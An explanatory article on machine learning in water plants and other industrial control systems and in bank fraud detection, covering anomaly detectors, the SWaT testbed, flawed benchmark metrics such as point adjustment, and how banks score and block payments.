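# Machine Learning in Industrial Control and Bank Fraud Detection: Failures, Attacks and Assurance

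## Where machine learning sits in plants and banks

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Water works, power stations and factories use machine-learning models to find failing equipment or signs of an intruder in sensor readings, and some let a model adjust the equipment. Banks use models to find fraud in payments and accounts. In both sectors, nearly every case that reaches the model is normal, some of the people behind the abnormal cases are trying to hide, and the decision often cannot wait for a person. But a plant can injure people, and the sectors also differ in how soon anyone learns whether the model was right and what anyone can do about a mistake.

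Operational technology (OT) means computers and devices that monitor or change physical equipment and processes, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. An industrial control system is OT that runs an industrial process. It consists of sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens.

### One reading in a water plant

A tank of treated water might need to stay at a level of four metres. A sensor measures the level and sends it as an electrical signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or motors according to fixed logic. The PLC compares the reading with the target value, called the setpoint, and automatically starts a pump if the level has dropped too far. A supervisory system collects readings from this and other controllers and displays them on the operator's screen, where a bad value sets off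 an alarm. A database called a historian stores each reading with its time. Months later, an engineer may copy the readings to the office network to plan repairs or train a model.

Each stop on this route belongs to a level of the Purdue model, the standard layering of plant and business networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, matches uses of AI to these levels. The table below gives one use for each level.

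| Purdue level | In the water plant | A use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump, valves | Supplying the readings that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | A small pre-trained model inside the controller that spots anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory system, operator screen | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting the operator |
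| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian | Predicting when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4: business network | Office systems at the site | Language models that help with paperwork and workflow |
| 5: enterprise network | Company-wide systems | Analysing plant and office data together for threats |

CISA treats levels 4 and 5 as one band, so the split between the last two rows is only illustrative. The guidance also mixes established uses with potential ones, so it shows where AI can be used rather than where it is in use. In general, predictive models work at levels 0 to 3, while language models work at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. The level matters because it limits what a mistake can do directly. A wrong answer inside the PLC can operate a pump, while one on the office network produces a bad maintenance plan that someone may still catch. Many plants also have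 a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when it reaches a dangerous limit.

### One payment in a bank

Suppose a customer uses a banking app to send £900 to someone they have never paid before. The bank checks the customer's identity, for instance with a password or fingerprint, and confirms that the account holds the money. A fraud model then calculates a score from what the bank knows about the payment, including the amount, the payee, the device, the time and how the customer usually behaves. The bank applies its rules to that score to choose what happens next. It normally approves a payment with a low score. A higher score may lead to a challenge, in which the bank asks for more proof of identity or warns the customer about scams, or to a review, in which it holds the payment while an investigator looks at it. If the score is very high,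 the bank may refuse the payment outright.

Banks need different evidence to detect different types of fraud. In unauthorised fraud, somebody other than the customer makes the payment, perhaps with a stolen card or from an account they have broken into. The bank can look for differences between this person and the real customer, such as an unfamiliar phone. In an authorised payment scam, a fraudster tricks the real customer into sending the money. The phone, password and fingerprint are all correct, so asking for more proof of identity doesn't help. The bank has to examine the payee's account and how unusual the payment is for this customer.

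Money-laundering monitoring differs from fraud detection in that it looks for people moving the proceeds of crime, who are often genuine account holders. The pattern may take many payments to emerge, much of the checking happens after the money has moved, and a suspicion commonly leads to a report to the authorities rather than a refused payment. The two tasks overlap because an account that receives money from a scam may also be used for the first step in laundering it.

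### Advising, raising alarms, acting

In plants and banks, a model's role matters at least as much as its accuracy. A model advises when it gives a person information for a decision, such as a recommended date for replacing a bearing. It raises alarms when it interrupts someone. It acts when its output changes a pump's speed or stops a payment before anyone has checked it. The same score can be used in any of these ways, depending on what the operator or bank connects it to.

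The phrase "human in the loop" can obscure whether a person reviews a model's output before or after the model acts. Between May and August 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI to detect fraud. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that the fraud models run in real time and generate alerts for expert investigators, and that every bank keeps some human involvement. At some banks, though, a person gets involved only after the model has acted, for example when a client complains. The ECB published the banks' own descriptions without assessing them.

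In plants, CISA advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but practice may be moving the other way. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), Robert M. Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, describes AI moving from supporting roles into the control loop, the cycle of measuring and adjusting that the tank's PLC performs. He reports that some operators are exploring agents in solar farms, wind farms and mines. An agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions through other systems. The article doesn't say how many sites are doing this, and Dragos sells security for them, so it is better evidence of the trend than of how widespread it is.

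### How a model learns, and how to count its mistakes

In supervised learning, a model trains on examples labelled with the right answer. A bank can supply past payments marked "fraud" or "genuine", and the model learns which combinations of facts tend to go with each. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the model learns the structure of the data. A plant may have years of ordinary readings and no recorded attacks, so it often trains an anomaly detector, a model that learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. The detector can also flag harmless changes, such as the opening of a new pipeline, which can look as unusual as an intrusion.

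Either kind of model usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert or takes an action. Suppose a bank processes 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The base rate, meaning how common fraud is among all the payments, is then 0.1%. With these invented but not outlandish numbers, the results at one threshold might be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
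|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real frauds that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine payments that it wrongly flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, here 80 of 1,079, or about 7%. An investigator reviewing the alerts would find roughly 12 genuine payments for every fraud. Precision is this low because genuine payments so outnumber frauds that even a 1% false positive rate produces far more false alerts than true ones.

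Overall accuracy is a poor guide in these conditions. The model in the table is right about 99.0% of payments, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of them. Raising the threshold might cut the false alarms to 100 and the detected frauds to 60. Precision would rise to 37.5%, but 20 more frauds would get through. Whether that is an improvement depends on the costs of a missed fraud and a false alarm, which cannot be determined from the model.

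### How the two sectors differ

The most obvious difference between plants and banks is the risk of physical harm. CISA's guidance concerns systems that can hurt people or damage property, such as those that operate a dam or treat wastewater. A bank's errors mostly cost money, but they can be serious for a household that loses its savings or cannot pay its rent because the bank has blocked a genuine transfer. Trouble at one bank can also spread. In November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability because of developments in AI, partly because financial firms depend on common technologies and providers.

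Mistakes are easier to put right in a bank than in a plant. A bank can refund a customer even when it cannot recover the transfer, though this moves the loss to the bank and the thief still has the money. If the bank wrongly refuses a payment, the customer can send it again. A plant operator can reopen a valve, but cannot undo a burst pipe or recover contaminated water that people have already drunk.

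The time available for a decision varies as much within each sector as between them. A card or instant payment needs an answer in seconds or less, while an investigator may spend days on a suspected laundering network. A large tank fills slowly enough for an operator to think, but some electrical equipment must respond in a fraction of a second. CISA warns that AI may be too slow for the strict timing of some OT, and that the delay matters more when the AI takes part in control.

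Banks can confirm fraud much more easily than plants can confirm attacks. Customers notice missing money and complain, which gives the bank a late and incomplete record of confirmed frauds. Some scam victims never report what happened, and when a bank refuses a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was genuine. A plant can confirm a worn bearing by opening the machine, but confirmed attacks are scarce, and the cause of an incident can stay unknown. Lee writes that too many industrial organisations cannot establish what happened, when or why, because they did not collect the data.

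The attackers also have different goals. A payment fraudster wants to steal money, preferably many times, through transactions that look ordinary. Criminals extort money from industrial companies too, but an attacker in a plant may want to disrupt the process itself. Lee describes groups that copied configuration files and alarm data to learn how physical processes work, and attributes a December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites to a group that had struck Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. A fraudster can test a bank's defences repeatedly with little effort, while a group preparing to disrupt a plant may spend months studying it for a single attack.

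### How many plants and banks use it

Adoption figures depend heavily on what the surveyor counts. The ECB collects data every year from the large banks it supervises, and in a February 2026 speech it put the share using AI "in some form", anywhere in the bank, at more than 85%. Fraud detection is a much narrower category. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that it grew between 2023 and 2024, based on returns from 107 and then 110 large banks. The ten fraud-detection banks in the ECB's workshops made up about 26% of the large banks reporting such a use "in production", meaning in live operation. That implies about 38 banks, or roughly a third of the 110, which is a rough inference but well below 85%.

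*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, drew answers from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% were using AI, against 75% in 2024, though the regulators caution that changes in respondents and scope limit the comparison. The figures count firms that reported using AI for any purpose.

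The 105 firms that completed the full survey also described the agents they had deployed. About 80% had agents that support decisions, and 46% had agents that carry out actions within set rules. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to use them in the coming year, for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments.

Official figures for industry are broader still, and the headline numbers don't separate out models that watch or adjust equipment. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The most common use was analysing written language, so a factory can be counted because of software in its sales office. In Germany, 37% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI of any kind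 in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

The evidence for water plants is thinner and unofficial. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a 2023 academic survey, found that 12 of 49 large US utilities had used some form of AI. They had used it in experimental, manual or partial models, not in fully integrated, continuing operation. *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a WaterWorld trade survey of 100 water and wastewater professionals, put the share of utilities using AI "at scale" at 2%.

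## How anomaly detectors watch industrial equipment

Most anomaly detectors for industrial equipment learn only from data recorded during normal operation. They estimate what each sensor should read, compare the estimate with the actual reading, and raise an alarm if the difference persists. This works for both faults and attacks, because a stuck valve and a forged valve signal can produce the same mismatch. The operator still has to find out whether a fault or an attack caused the alarm.

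### From a reading to an alarm

A detector for the tank that should hold four metres of water might receive the level in millimetres, the inflow in litres per second and the position of a valve as 0 or 1. It first scales the signals, often so that each runs from 0 to 1 over the training data, because otherwise the level would dominate merely by having bigger numbers. It then estimates what the readings should be. Some models forecast them from earlier readings, while others compress the current readings and try to reconstruct them. For each sensor, the residual is the difference between the reading x(t) and the estimate x̂(t):

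r(t) = x(t) − x̂(t)

Sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so the residual is almost never zero, and a detector that raised an alarm at every brief jump would be useless. In *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) divided each sensor's residual by its largest residual in training, took the highest result across all sensors, and raised an alarm only if that value stayed above a threshold for a set time.

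The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up the residuals instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − d)

Here d is an allowance for ordinary error. A residual larger than d increases the sum S, and a smaller one reduces it towards zero. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit. In the invented series below, the residuals are in unscaled millimetres, d is 3 and the limit is 6.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
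|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Size of residual | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The biggest residual, at reading 4, doesn't set off the alarm, because the next reading is close to the estimate again and the sum falls. From reading 6 onwards the residuals are smaller but persist, and the sum passes the limit at reading 9. A threshold on single readings couldn't separate these two events, since any value low enough to catch the later residuals of 5 would also catch the residual of 6 at reading 4.

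Raising the limit or d reduces false alarms, but a higher limit delays every alarm, and a higher d lets larger deviations go undetected. A deviation that stays below d never accumulates, however long it lasts, so a patient attacker can try to keep the deviation below d.

### Estimating what is normal

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest of the common models. In a tank with a steady outflow, the inflow and the speed at which the level rises go up and down together, so a plot of one against the other gives points close to a straight line. PCA finds that line. With dozens of signals, it finds a flat surface of fewer dimensions that passes as close as possible to the normal data. If the columns of a matrix U are the perpendicular, unit-length directions that span this surface, and x is a reading with the training average subtracted, the reconstruction is x̂ = UUᵀx and the residual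 is x − x̂. A reading with a high inflow and a level that isn't rising lies far from the line, even if each value is ordinary on its own. Plain PCA treats each reading separately, but a windowed version stacks several consecutive readings into one vector, so it can also capture how the signals change over time.

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it in a narrow middle layer. Without non-linear steps, it amounts to PCA (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*). Non-linear steps let it follow curved relationships that PCA can only approximate with a flat surface. This flexibility can also weaken detection. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) cites several experiments in which autoencoders reconstructed abnormal inputs well, leaving a small residual where the operator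 needs a large one to notice the anomaly.

Forecasting networks predict the next readings from the previous ones. Some are recurrent and carry a memory from step to step. Others are convolutional and slide small filters along recent data. Kravchik and Shabtai found that a network forecasting a single signal tends to rely on that signal's latest values, so it mostly detects abrupt changes. When the network had to predict further ahead, it detected more attacks but also raised more false alarms.

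In a physical-invariant check, an engineer writes down what must hold, for instance that a tank's level rises when its inlet valve is open and its outlet pump is off, and the detector looks for violations. It doesn't need to learn a statistical model. Such a rule applies even to attacks that nobody has recorded, and a violation points to particular equipment. But the rules have to fit the plant. In *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026), a detector that relied on physical constraints did much worse on BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network, than on HAI, a data set with tightly coupled industrial processes. Precision fell and false alarms rose, which the paper attributes to a poor match between the constraints and the hydraulics. A sufficiently exact model can still do very well. The best entry in the original BATADAL competition came from a team that reproduced the network's hydraulics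 in software, according to Kravchik and Shabtai, who doubt that anyone could do the same for most real plants.

### The small plant behind much of the evidence

Much of what researchers know about these detectors comes from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. This working plant purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages, including chemical dosing, ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis, and each stage has its own PLC. The plant has 25 sensors and 26 actuators, which are the pumps and valves that change the process, according to *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues, 2017).

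The best-known recording, made in 2015, contains these 51 signals, sampled once a second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven days, and the researchers carried out 36 attacks over the other four. They intercepted messages on the plant's network and altered the sensor values or commands in them. In 26 attacks, they changed a single point in a single stage. In one of the more complex attacks, they fixed the first tank's level reading at 700 millimetres and kept the outflow pump running for 20 minutes to drain the tank. They usually made no attempt to hide the physical effects, so SWaT is a fairly easy test of whether a detector could catch a careful intruder.

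Some of the labelled attacks never worked as intended, and some of the labelled start and end times are wrong. Papers also count the attacks differently. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) counts 41, while *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) finds 35 unbroken stretches of attack, including a ten-hour disruption of filtration.

That single attack has a large effect on the scores. *SRLR* (2025) reports that the test data contain 449,919 readings, about 12.14% of them under attack. Those attack readings cover roughly 15 hours, so the ten-hour attack accounts for about two-thirds of them. When scored second by second, a detector that caught only this attack would have a recall of about 66%, while one that caught all the others but missed this one would have a recall of about 34%.

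### Simple models against neural networks

Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into a single number, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2018) reported that small convolutional networks beat larger recurrent ones on SWaT, detecting 31 of the 36 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai extended the work in 2019 and added PCA as a baseline. Windowed PCA slightly outperformed the convolutional network, and they wrote that they were "very surprised" by how well PCA did.

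The table lists their F1 scores alongside newer ones from *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), which also covers WADI, a water distribution testbed built by the SWaT team.

| Detector | SWaT (2019) | SWaT (2025) | WADI (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PCA | 0.817 | 0.348 | 0.328 |
| Windowed PCA | 0.879 | – | – |
| Autoencoder | 0.844 | 0.314 | 0.244 |
| Convolutional network | 0.871 | 0.416 | 0.289 |
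| Random scores | – | 0.079 | 0.032 |

Data preparation and testing differed between the two works, so only results within the same column can be safely compared. The newer results support part of the 2019 finding. PCA still beats the autoencoder on both testbeds, but the convolutional network now scores higher than PCA on SWaT and lower on WADI. The area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. On SWaT, all three models have an AUC of about 0.92 in the 2025 work.

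Kravchik and Shabtai's explanation is that many relationships between SWaT's signals are linear, which leaves little else for a network to learn. Sarfraz and colleagues later tested this more directly by reducing trained state-of-the-art networks to linear models, which performed about as well. The choice of network and its settings generally matters little for detectors that work by reconstruction, and many published networks are larger than they need to be. PCA also needs far fewer computing resources. On BATADAL, Kravchik and Shabtai's smallest PCA model took up 6 kilobytes, compared with about 3,700 for an eight-layer convolutional network. Inoue and colleagues needed about two weeks to train a recurrent network on SWaT.

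PCA is not the best choice everywhere. Kravchik and Shabtai tried ten window lengths on SWaT, and F1 ranged from 0.817 to 0.879. PCA's lead over the convolutional network is smaller than the effect of changing the window length. On BATADAL, the windows made PCA much worse, and an autoencoder did best.

Data preparation can matter more than any of these choices. Kravchik and Shabtai removed sensors whose readings had shifted between the normal week and the attack days, because those sensors would have caused many false alarms. They identified the sensors by comparing the training data with the test data, which the operator of a live plant can't do in advance. Inoue and colleagues found an even larger effect with a one-class support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary around the normal data. Its F1 was 20% to 30% when they scaled the test readings by the average and spread of the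 training data, and nearly 80% when they used the average and spread of the test data. A live detector couldn't scale readings the second way, because it would need data that hadn't arrived yet.

More recent comparisons still give little reason to prefer complex detectors. In *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches*, Gümüş, Erten and Aydilek (2026) tested five networks on six data sets. The best F1 on SWaT was 0.509, but some of the same networks scored close to 1.0 on three of the other data sets, so a near-perfect score may reflect the data more than the network. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) had already argued that no paper gave strong, reproducible evidence for deep learning over much simpler methods. In the dissertation *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection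 Research*, Wolsing (2026) found that the field still concentrated on complex detectors with little justification, and built lightweight ones that worked well.

Large language models have done poorly as anomaly detectors so far. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026) tested one on SWaT. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that the model ran out of memory on a machine with 96 gigabytes when it had to cover the whole plant, and alerted almost constantly on most of the individual stages.

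### When one flagged second counts as ten minutes

Many published scores are much higher than those in the 2025 columns, and a scoring convention called point adjustment explains much of the gap. If an attack lasts 600 seconds and the detector flags only one of them, recall counted second by second is 1/600, or about 0.17%. Point adjustment counts the whole attack as detected if any second of it is flagged, so recall rises to 100%.

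Point adjustment counts every second of an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them. The idea is sensible because, as *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains, an operator who gets one alert can look into the incident and find the rest of the attack. But false alarms are still counted second by second, so a useless detector can score well. Consider a program that ignores the sensors and flags 1% of seconds at random in a 10,000-second recording that includes a ten-minute attack. On average it flags 6 attacked seconds and 94 normal ones, for an F1 of about 0.02. But it has a 99.8% chance of hitting the attack at least once, and point adjustment then turns the 6 hits into 600. Precision rises from 6% to about 86%, recall from 1% to 100%, and F1 to 0.93.

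Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could beat the best published detectors under point adjustment. The longer the attacks, the closer their results get to perfect, so SWaT is especially vulnerable because its test data includes a ten-hour attack. *Navigating the Metric Maze* notes that calculating precision before the adjustment is a simple fix. In the example, precision would stay at 6%, so the program would not look like a working detector. Other versions of point adjustment give credit only if the detector flags a minimum share of the attack or flags it soon after it begins.

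These and other replacements work better, but repeated attempts can still inflate scores on some of them. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested random detectors with the newer metrics on six benchmarks, though not on SWaT. A single random run seldom scored close to the best real detector. When Lyu kept the best of several random runs, one popular metric, affiliation-F1, became easy to game after three tries, and metrics in the same family as the AUC after about ten. Scores barely changed on metrics built from precision and recall, or on the version of point adjustment that requires a minimum share. This matters because researchers commonly try many settings and publish the best result.

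A detector can also be good at scoring attacks above normal readings and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) examined two neural detectors with AUCs of 0.814 and 0.836 on SWaT. With thresholds set on the normal training data, both flagged about 80% of normal readings. A third detector, TranAD, ranked the attacks worse than chance, partly because of the longest attack. Without that attack, its AUC was 0.542, or 0.666 after an update to what it treated as normal operation.

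*PhaseNet++* (2026) follows stricter practice. It omits point adjustment and sets the threshold from held-out normal data rather than the attack labels. But attacks make up 546 of its 2,626 test windows, or about 21%. They would be far rarer in a working plant, so the detector's precision would be much lower there, for the same reason as in the payment example.

### Attacks missing from the training data

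Some industrial detectors, like the fraud models in banks, do learn from labelled attacks. They can reach detection rates above 99%, but usually in tests on the same kinds of attack that they trained on. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested three published detectors on new kinds. They used 274,628 network messages from a small gas-pipeline system. About 22% of the messages belonged to attacks, which covered 35 types in seven categories. The researchers removed one category at a time from the training data and checked whether the detectors could still find it.

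The detectors often missed attacks from categories that had been left out of their training data. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, detected 97.8% of the messages that tampered with the controller's parameters when it had trained on that category, but only 2.2% when it hadn't. For malicious commands that changed the state of the equipment, a recurrent network's detection rate fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision hardly changed, so reporting only precision would have hidden the problem. Two of the detectors still found nearly all the attacks in one omitted category.

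Three attack types sent random pressure readings. Two included absurd values, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors could find these attacks without having trained on them. The third sent values mostly within the normal range, such as 7.52, and recall dropped sharply when it was left out of training. Kus and colleagues conclude that the models had largely memorised known attacks, although anomaly detection is meant to find unknown ones.

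Training only on normal data avoids this weakness but usually brings more false alarms. Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021), in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems*, report results for both approaches on SWaT. A network trained on labelled attacks detected over 99.93% of known attacks without a false alarm, but missed new ones. Among four methods that learned without labels, false alarms made up 35% of alerts for the best and 64% for the worst, PCA. This suggests that PCA's good results elsewhere depended heavily on choosing the right sensors and alarm rule.

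### Detectors on a running plant

Raman and colleagues also tested detectors on SWaT while it was operating, which is harder than replaying a recording. Their most successful approach used a small forecasting network for each flow meter and level sensor and applied the cumulative-sum rule to the residuals. It detected about 99.91% of anomalies in those components with no false alarms. During attacks on the running plant, the cumulative-sum rule was the fastest of the statistical rules they compared, detecting attacks in less than nine seconds. Having a separate model for each sensor also shows the operator where to look. But these models don't account for how the components affect one another, so they can miss an attack that keeps each reading plausible, and they don't work for equipment that is simply open or closed.

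Knowledge of the plant's design helped with the first of these limits. The Singapore researchers built autoencoders for SWaT and found that six small ones, each monitoring one stage, did better than a single large one monitoring every stage. Detectors that used the relationships between components shown in the plant's engineering diagrams did better still.

Many of the difficulties came from ordinary plant changes and data faults rather than attacks. A detector trained on the 2015 recording raised false alarms in 2020 because operators were letting one tank drop to 250 millimetres instead of 800, and because an ageing valve took 12 to 15 seconds to move instead of 7 to 9. Lost network packets and other glitches in the data feed also looked like anomalies, so the researchers added a filter for invalid data and made the detector wait before raising an alarm. *Challenges in Machine Learning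 based approaches for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, by the same team (Ahmed, Raman and Mathur), describes a pH model whose residuals changed completely on the live plant because the incoming water had a different acidity from the water used in training. Server load also made readings arrive at uneven intervals, which disrupted detectors trained on regular ones.

For a city-scale plant, Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a detector should catch at least 99% of anomalies and raise less than one false alarm in six months. This is their own judgement, since the field has no accepted standard. The target is very demanding because a detector that checks the plant every second makes nearly 16 million decisions in six months. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of normal readings, it would flag 864 seconds a day. The 11-day SWaT recording is much too short to establish whether any detector meets the target,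 because a detector that raised no false alarms during it could still raise dozens in six months.

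## How banks score payments for fraud

Unlike industrial plants, banks have many recorded cases to learn from. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body, counts about 4.1 million confirmed cases of payment fraud in the UK in 2025. Each bank can train a supervised model on its own cases, but these records are late and incomplete, and some are based on false reports.

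### From a payment to a score

The £900 payment to a new payee reaches the bank as a short record with the amount, the time, the two account numbers and an identifier for the phone. These raw fields reveal little by themselves, because £900 is an ordinary payment for one customer and an extraordinary one for another. The bank therefore computes features, values that compare the payment with the customer's history. For an invented customer, they might include these:

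| Feature | How the bank computes it | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| Amount against usual amount | £900 divided by the customer's median payment, £45 | 20 |
| New payee | Whether the customer has never paid this account | Yes |
| New device | Whether the customer has never used this phone | No |
| Payments in the last hour | A count, including this one | 3 |

In training, each feature must use only information the bank would have had when it decided on the payment. This rule is easy to break by accident, for example by counting every payment in the same clock hour, including those made after the one being scored. The model then does better in tests than it will in use, like the SWaT detector that needed the average of readings that hadn't arrived yet.

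In *PRAGMA* (2026), Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues describe a model for the banking app Revolut that may have to produce a score before a customer's latest actions reach it. They imitated this delay by deleting the most recent events, and fraud precision and recall each fell by no more than 0.2%.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* that the whole process at the payments company Ant International has to finish within 250 milliseconds, while the customer waits. Fetching the histories takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and running the model takes about 47 on average. A separate system then combines the score with the company's rules and chooses the action.

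### Why boosted trees became common

A decision tree sorts payments with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the payee is new and whether the amount is more than ten times the usual one. A single small tree is crude. Gradient boosting adds up many of them, training each new tree to correct the errors that the earlier ones left. The sum F is in log-odds, which a standard formula converts into a probability:

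F = F₀ + h₁ + h₂ + … and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the trees' contributions, and F₀ comes from the base rate. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, F₀ is ln(0.001/0.999), or about −6.9. Suppose the trees that check the amount and the payee add 2.1, those that check recent payments add 1.2, and those that check the phone subtract 0.3 because the customer has used it before. F is then −3.9 and p is about 2%, which is 20 times the base rate but still leaves a 98% chance that the payment is genuine.

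Trees suit this kind of table, which mixes pounds, counts, yes-or-no answers and blanks. A tree only checks which side of a cut-off a value falls on, so the bank doesn't have to scale the columns, as it would for a detector like the one in a plant. Trees also learn combinations, such as a large payment to a new payee, without anyone having to specify them. *RGH-GNN* (2026) describes gradient boosting as better than deep learning on structured tables. Trees are also easier to explain, which matters when a bank has to justify refusing a payment. According to *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), methods for explaining deep networks more often rely on approximation.

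### What histories and connections add

Boosted trees can only use the features that people build for them, whereas a sequence model takes in the payments themselves, in order. A £1 purchase followed by two of £400 may mean a thief is testing a stolen card, while the same purchases in a different order may just be shopping. A feature that counts payments in the last hour would be 3 in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish them.

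Large transaction models apply this idea to billions of events, most of them without a fraud label. Ostroukhov and colleagues trained one on 24 billion events from 26 million user records by hiding parts of each history and having the model fill them in, then adapted it to fraud using labelled cases. Its recall was 64.7% higher and its precision 16.7% higher than those of Revolut's specialised model. These are relative gains, and Revolut does not disclose the actual rates. Recall could have risen from 40% to 66%, or from 10% to 16%. In the second case, the model would still miss most fraud.

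Visa's researchers trained a similar model to predict a card's next transaction and the network's response to the current one, such as an approval or a refusal. Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) report in *TREASURE* that the model improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over Visa's production systems. That figure is also relative, and it measures the detection of abnormal behaviour rather than confirmed fraud.

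An account's history can look normal even when its connections are suspicious, such as when one phone has logged in to a dozen customers' accounts. A graph represents accounts, cards and devices as points and the interactions between them as links. The simplest way to use a graph is to calculate values from it, such as the number of accounts that share a phone, and add them to the table used by the decision trees. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) tested 24 graph signals and found that most categories of signal improved fraud classification.

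Banks' need for graph neural networks, which learn from the links directly, is less clear. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) found that ordinary boosted trees beat every graph network tested on insurance fraud. Giving the trees information about neighbouring companies and people improved them only slightly, partly because the most useful feature, a company's legal form, was already in the ordinary table.

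Connections between customers probably matter more in detecting money laundering than in detecting fraud. Revolut's large model, which processes each customer's history separately, scored 47.1% below the bank's existing laundering model, which uses information from across the network. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the researchers used only a simple linear model on top of the large one, and that method had done worse than fuller adaptation on their fraud task.

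Ant's model combines histories, a table of features and a graph. Its live trial is the most informative of these tests. From June 2026, the company randomly assigned card payments to three models. For the first eight weeks, the models scored payments without blocking any, and the researchers later checked how many confirmed frauds were in each model's top 0.5% of scores. For the next ten weeks, the company used each model's scores to decide which payments to stop, up to a limit of 0.5%.

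| Model | Recall, without blocking | Chargeback rate, with blocking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Boosted trees | 7.4% | Baseline |
| Neural network for tables | 16.5% | 12.7% lower |
| Large transaction model | 29.8% | 28.3% lower |

This is better evidence than a replay of old data, because each model's decisions affected real losses. But the trial compares whole systems, so some of the gain may come from richer data rather than the type of model. Even the best of the three missed about 70% of the fraud at this limit. Han and colleagues also report a 37.9% fall in losses over the entire trial. This figure is harder to interpret because it includes the eight weeks without blocking, which should have made the difference between the models smaller, not larger. The two results may cover different sets of businesses.

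### When blocking is worth it

A probability doesn't tell the bank what to do. Let L be the loss if a fraud passes and C the cost of blocking a good payment, including staff time, complaints and customers who leave. If the payment is fraudulent with probability p, allowing it costs pL on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)C. Blocking is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (L + C).

If a missed fraud costs £500 (L) and blocking a genuine payment costs £10 (C), the cut-off is a fraud probability of 10/510, or about 2%. Of every 50 payments blocked at that probability, about 49 are genuine, but blocking those 49 costs £490, slightly less than the £500 cost of missing one fraud.

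The cut-off falls as the amount at risk rises. It is 33% for a £20 payment but about 1.1% for a £900 payment, so the bank would block the payment in the example above, which had a 2% chance of being fraudulent. A bank that uses one cut-off for every payment therefore blocks too many small payments and too few large ones.

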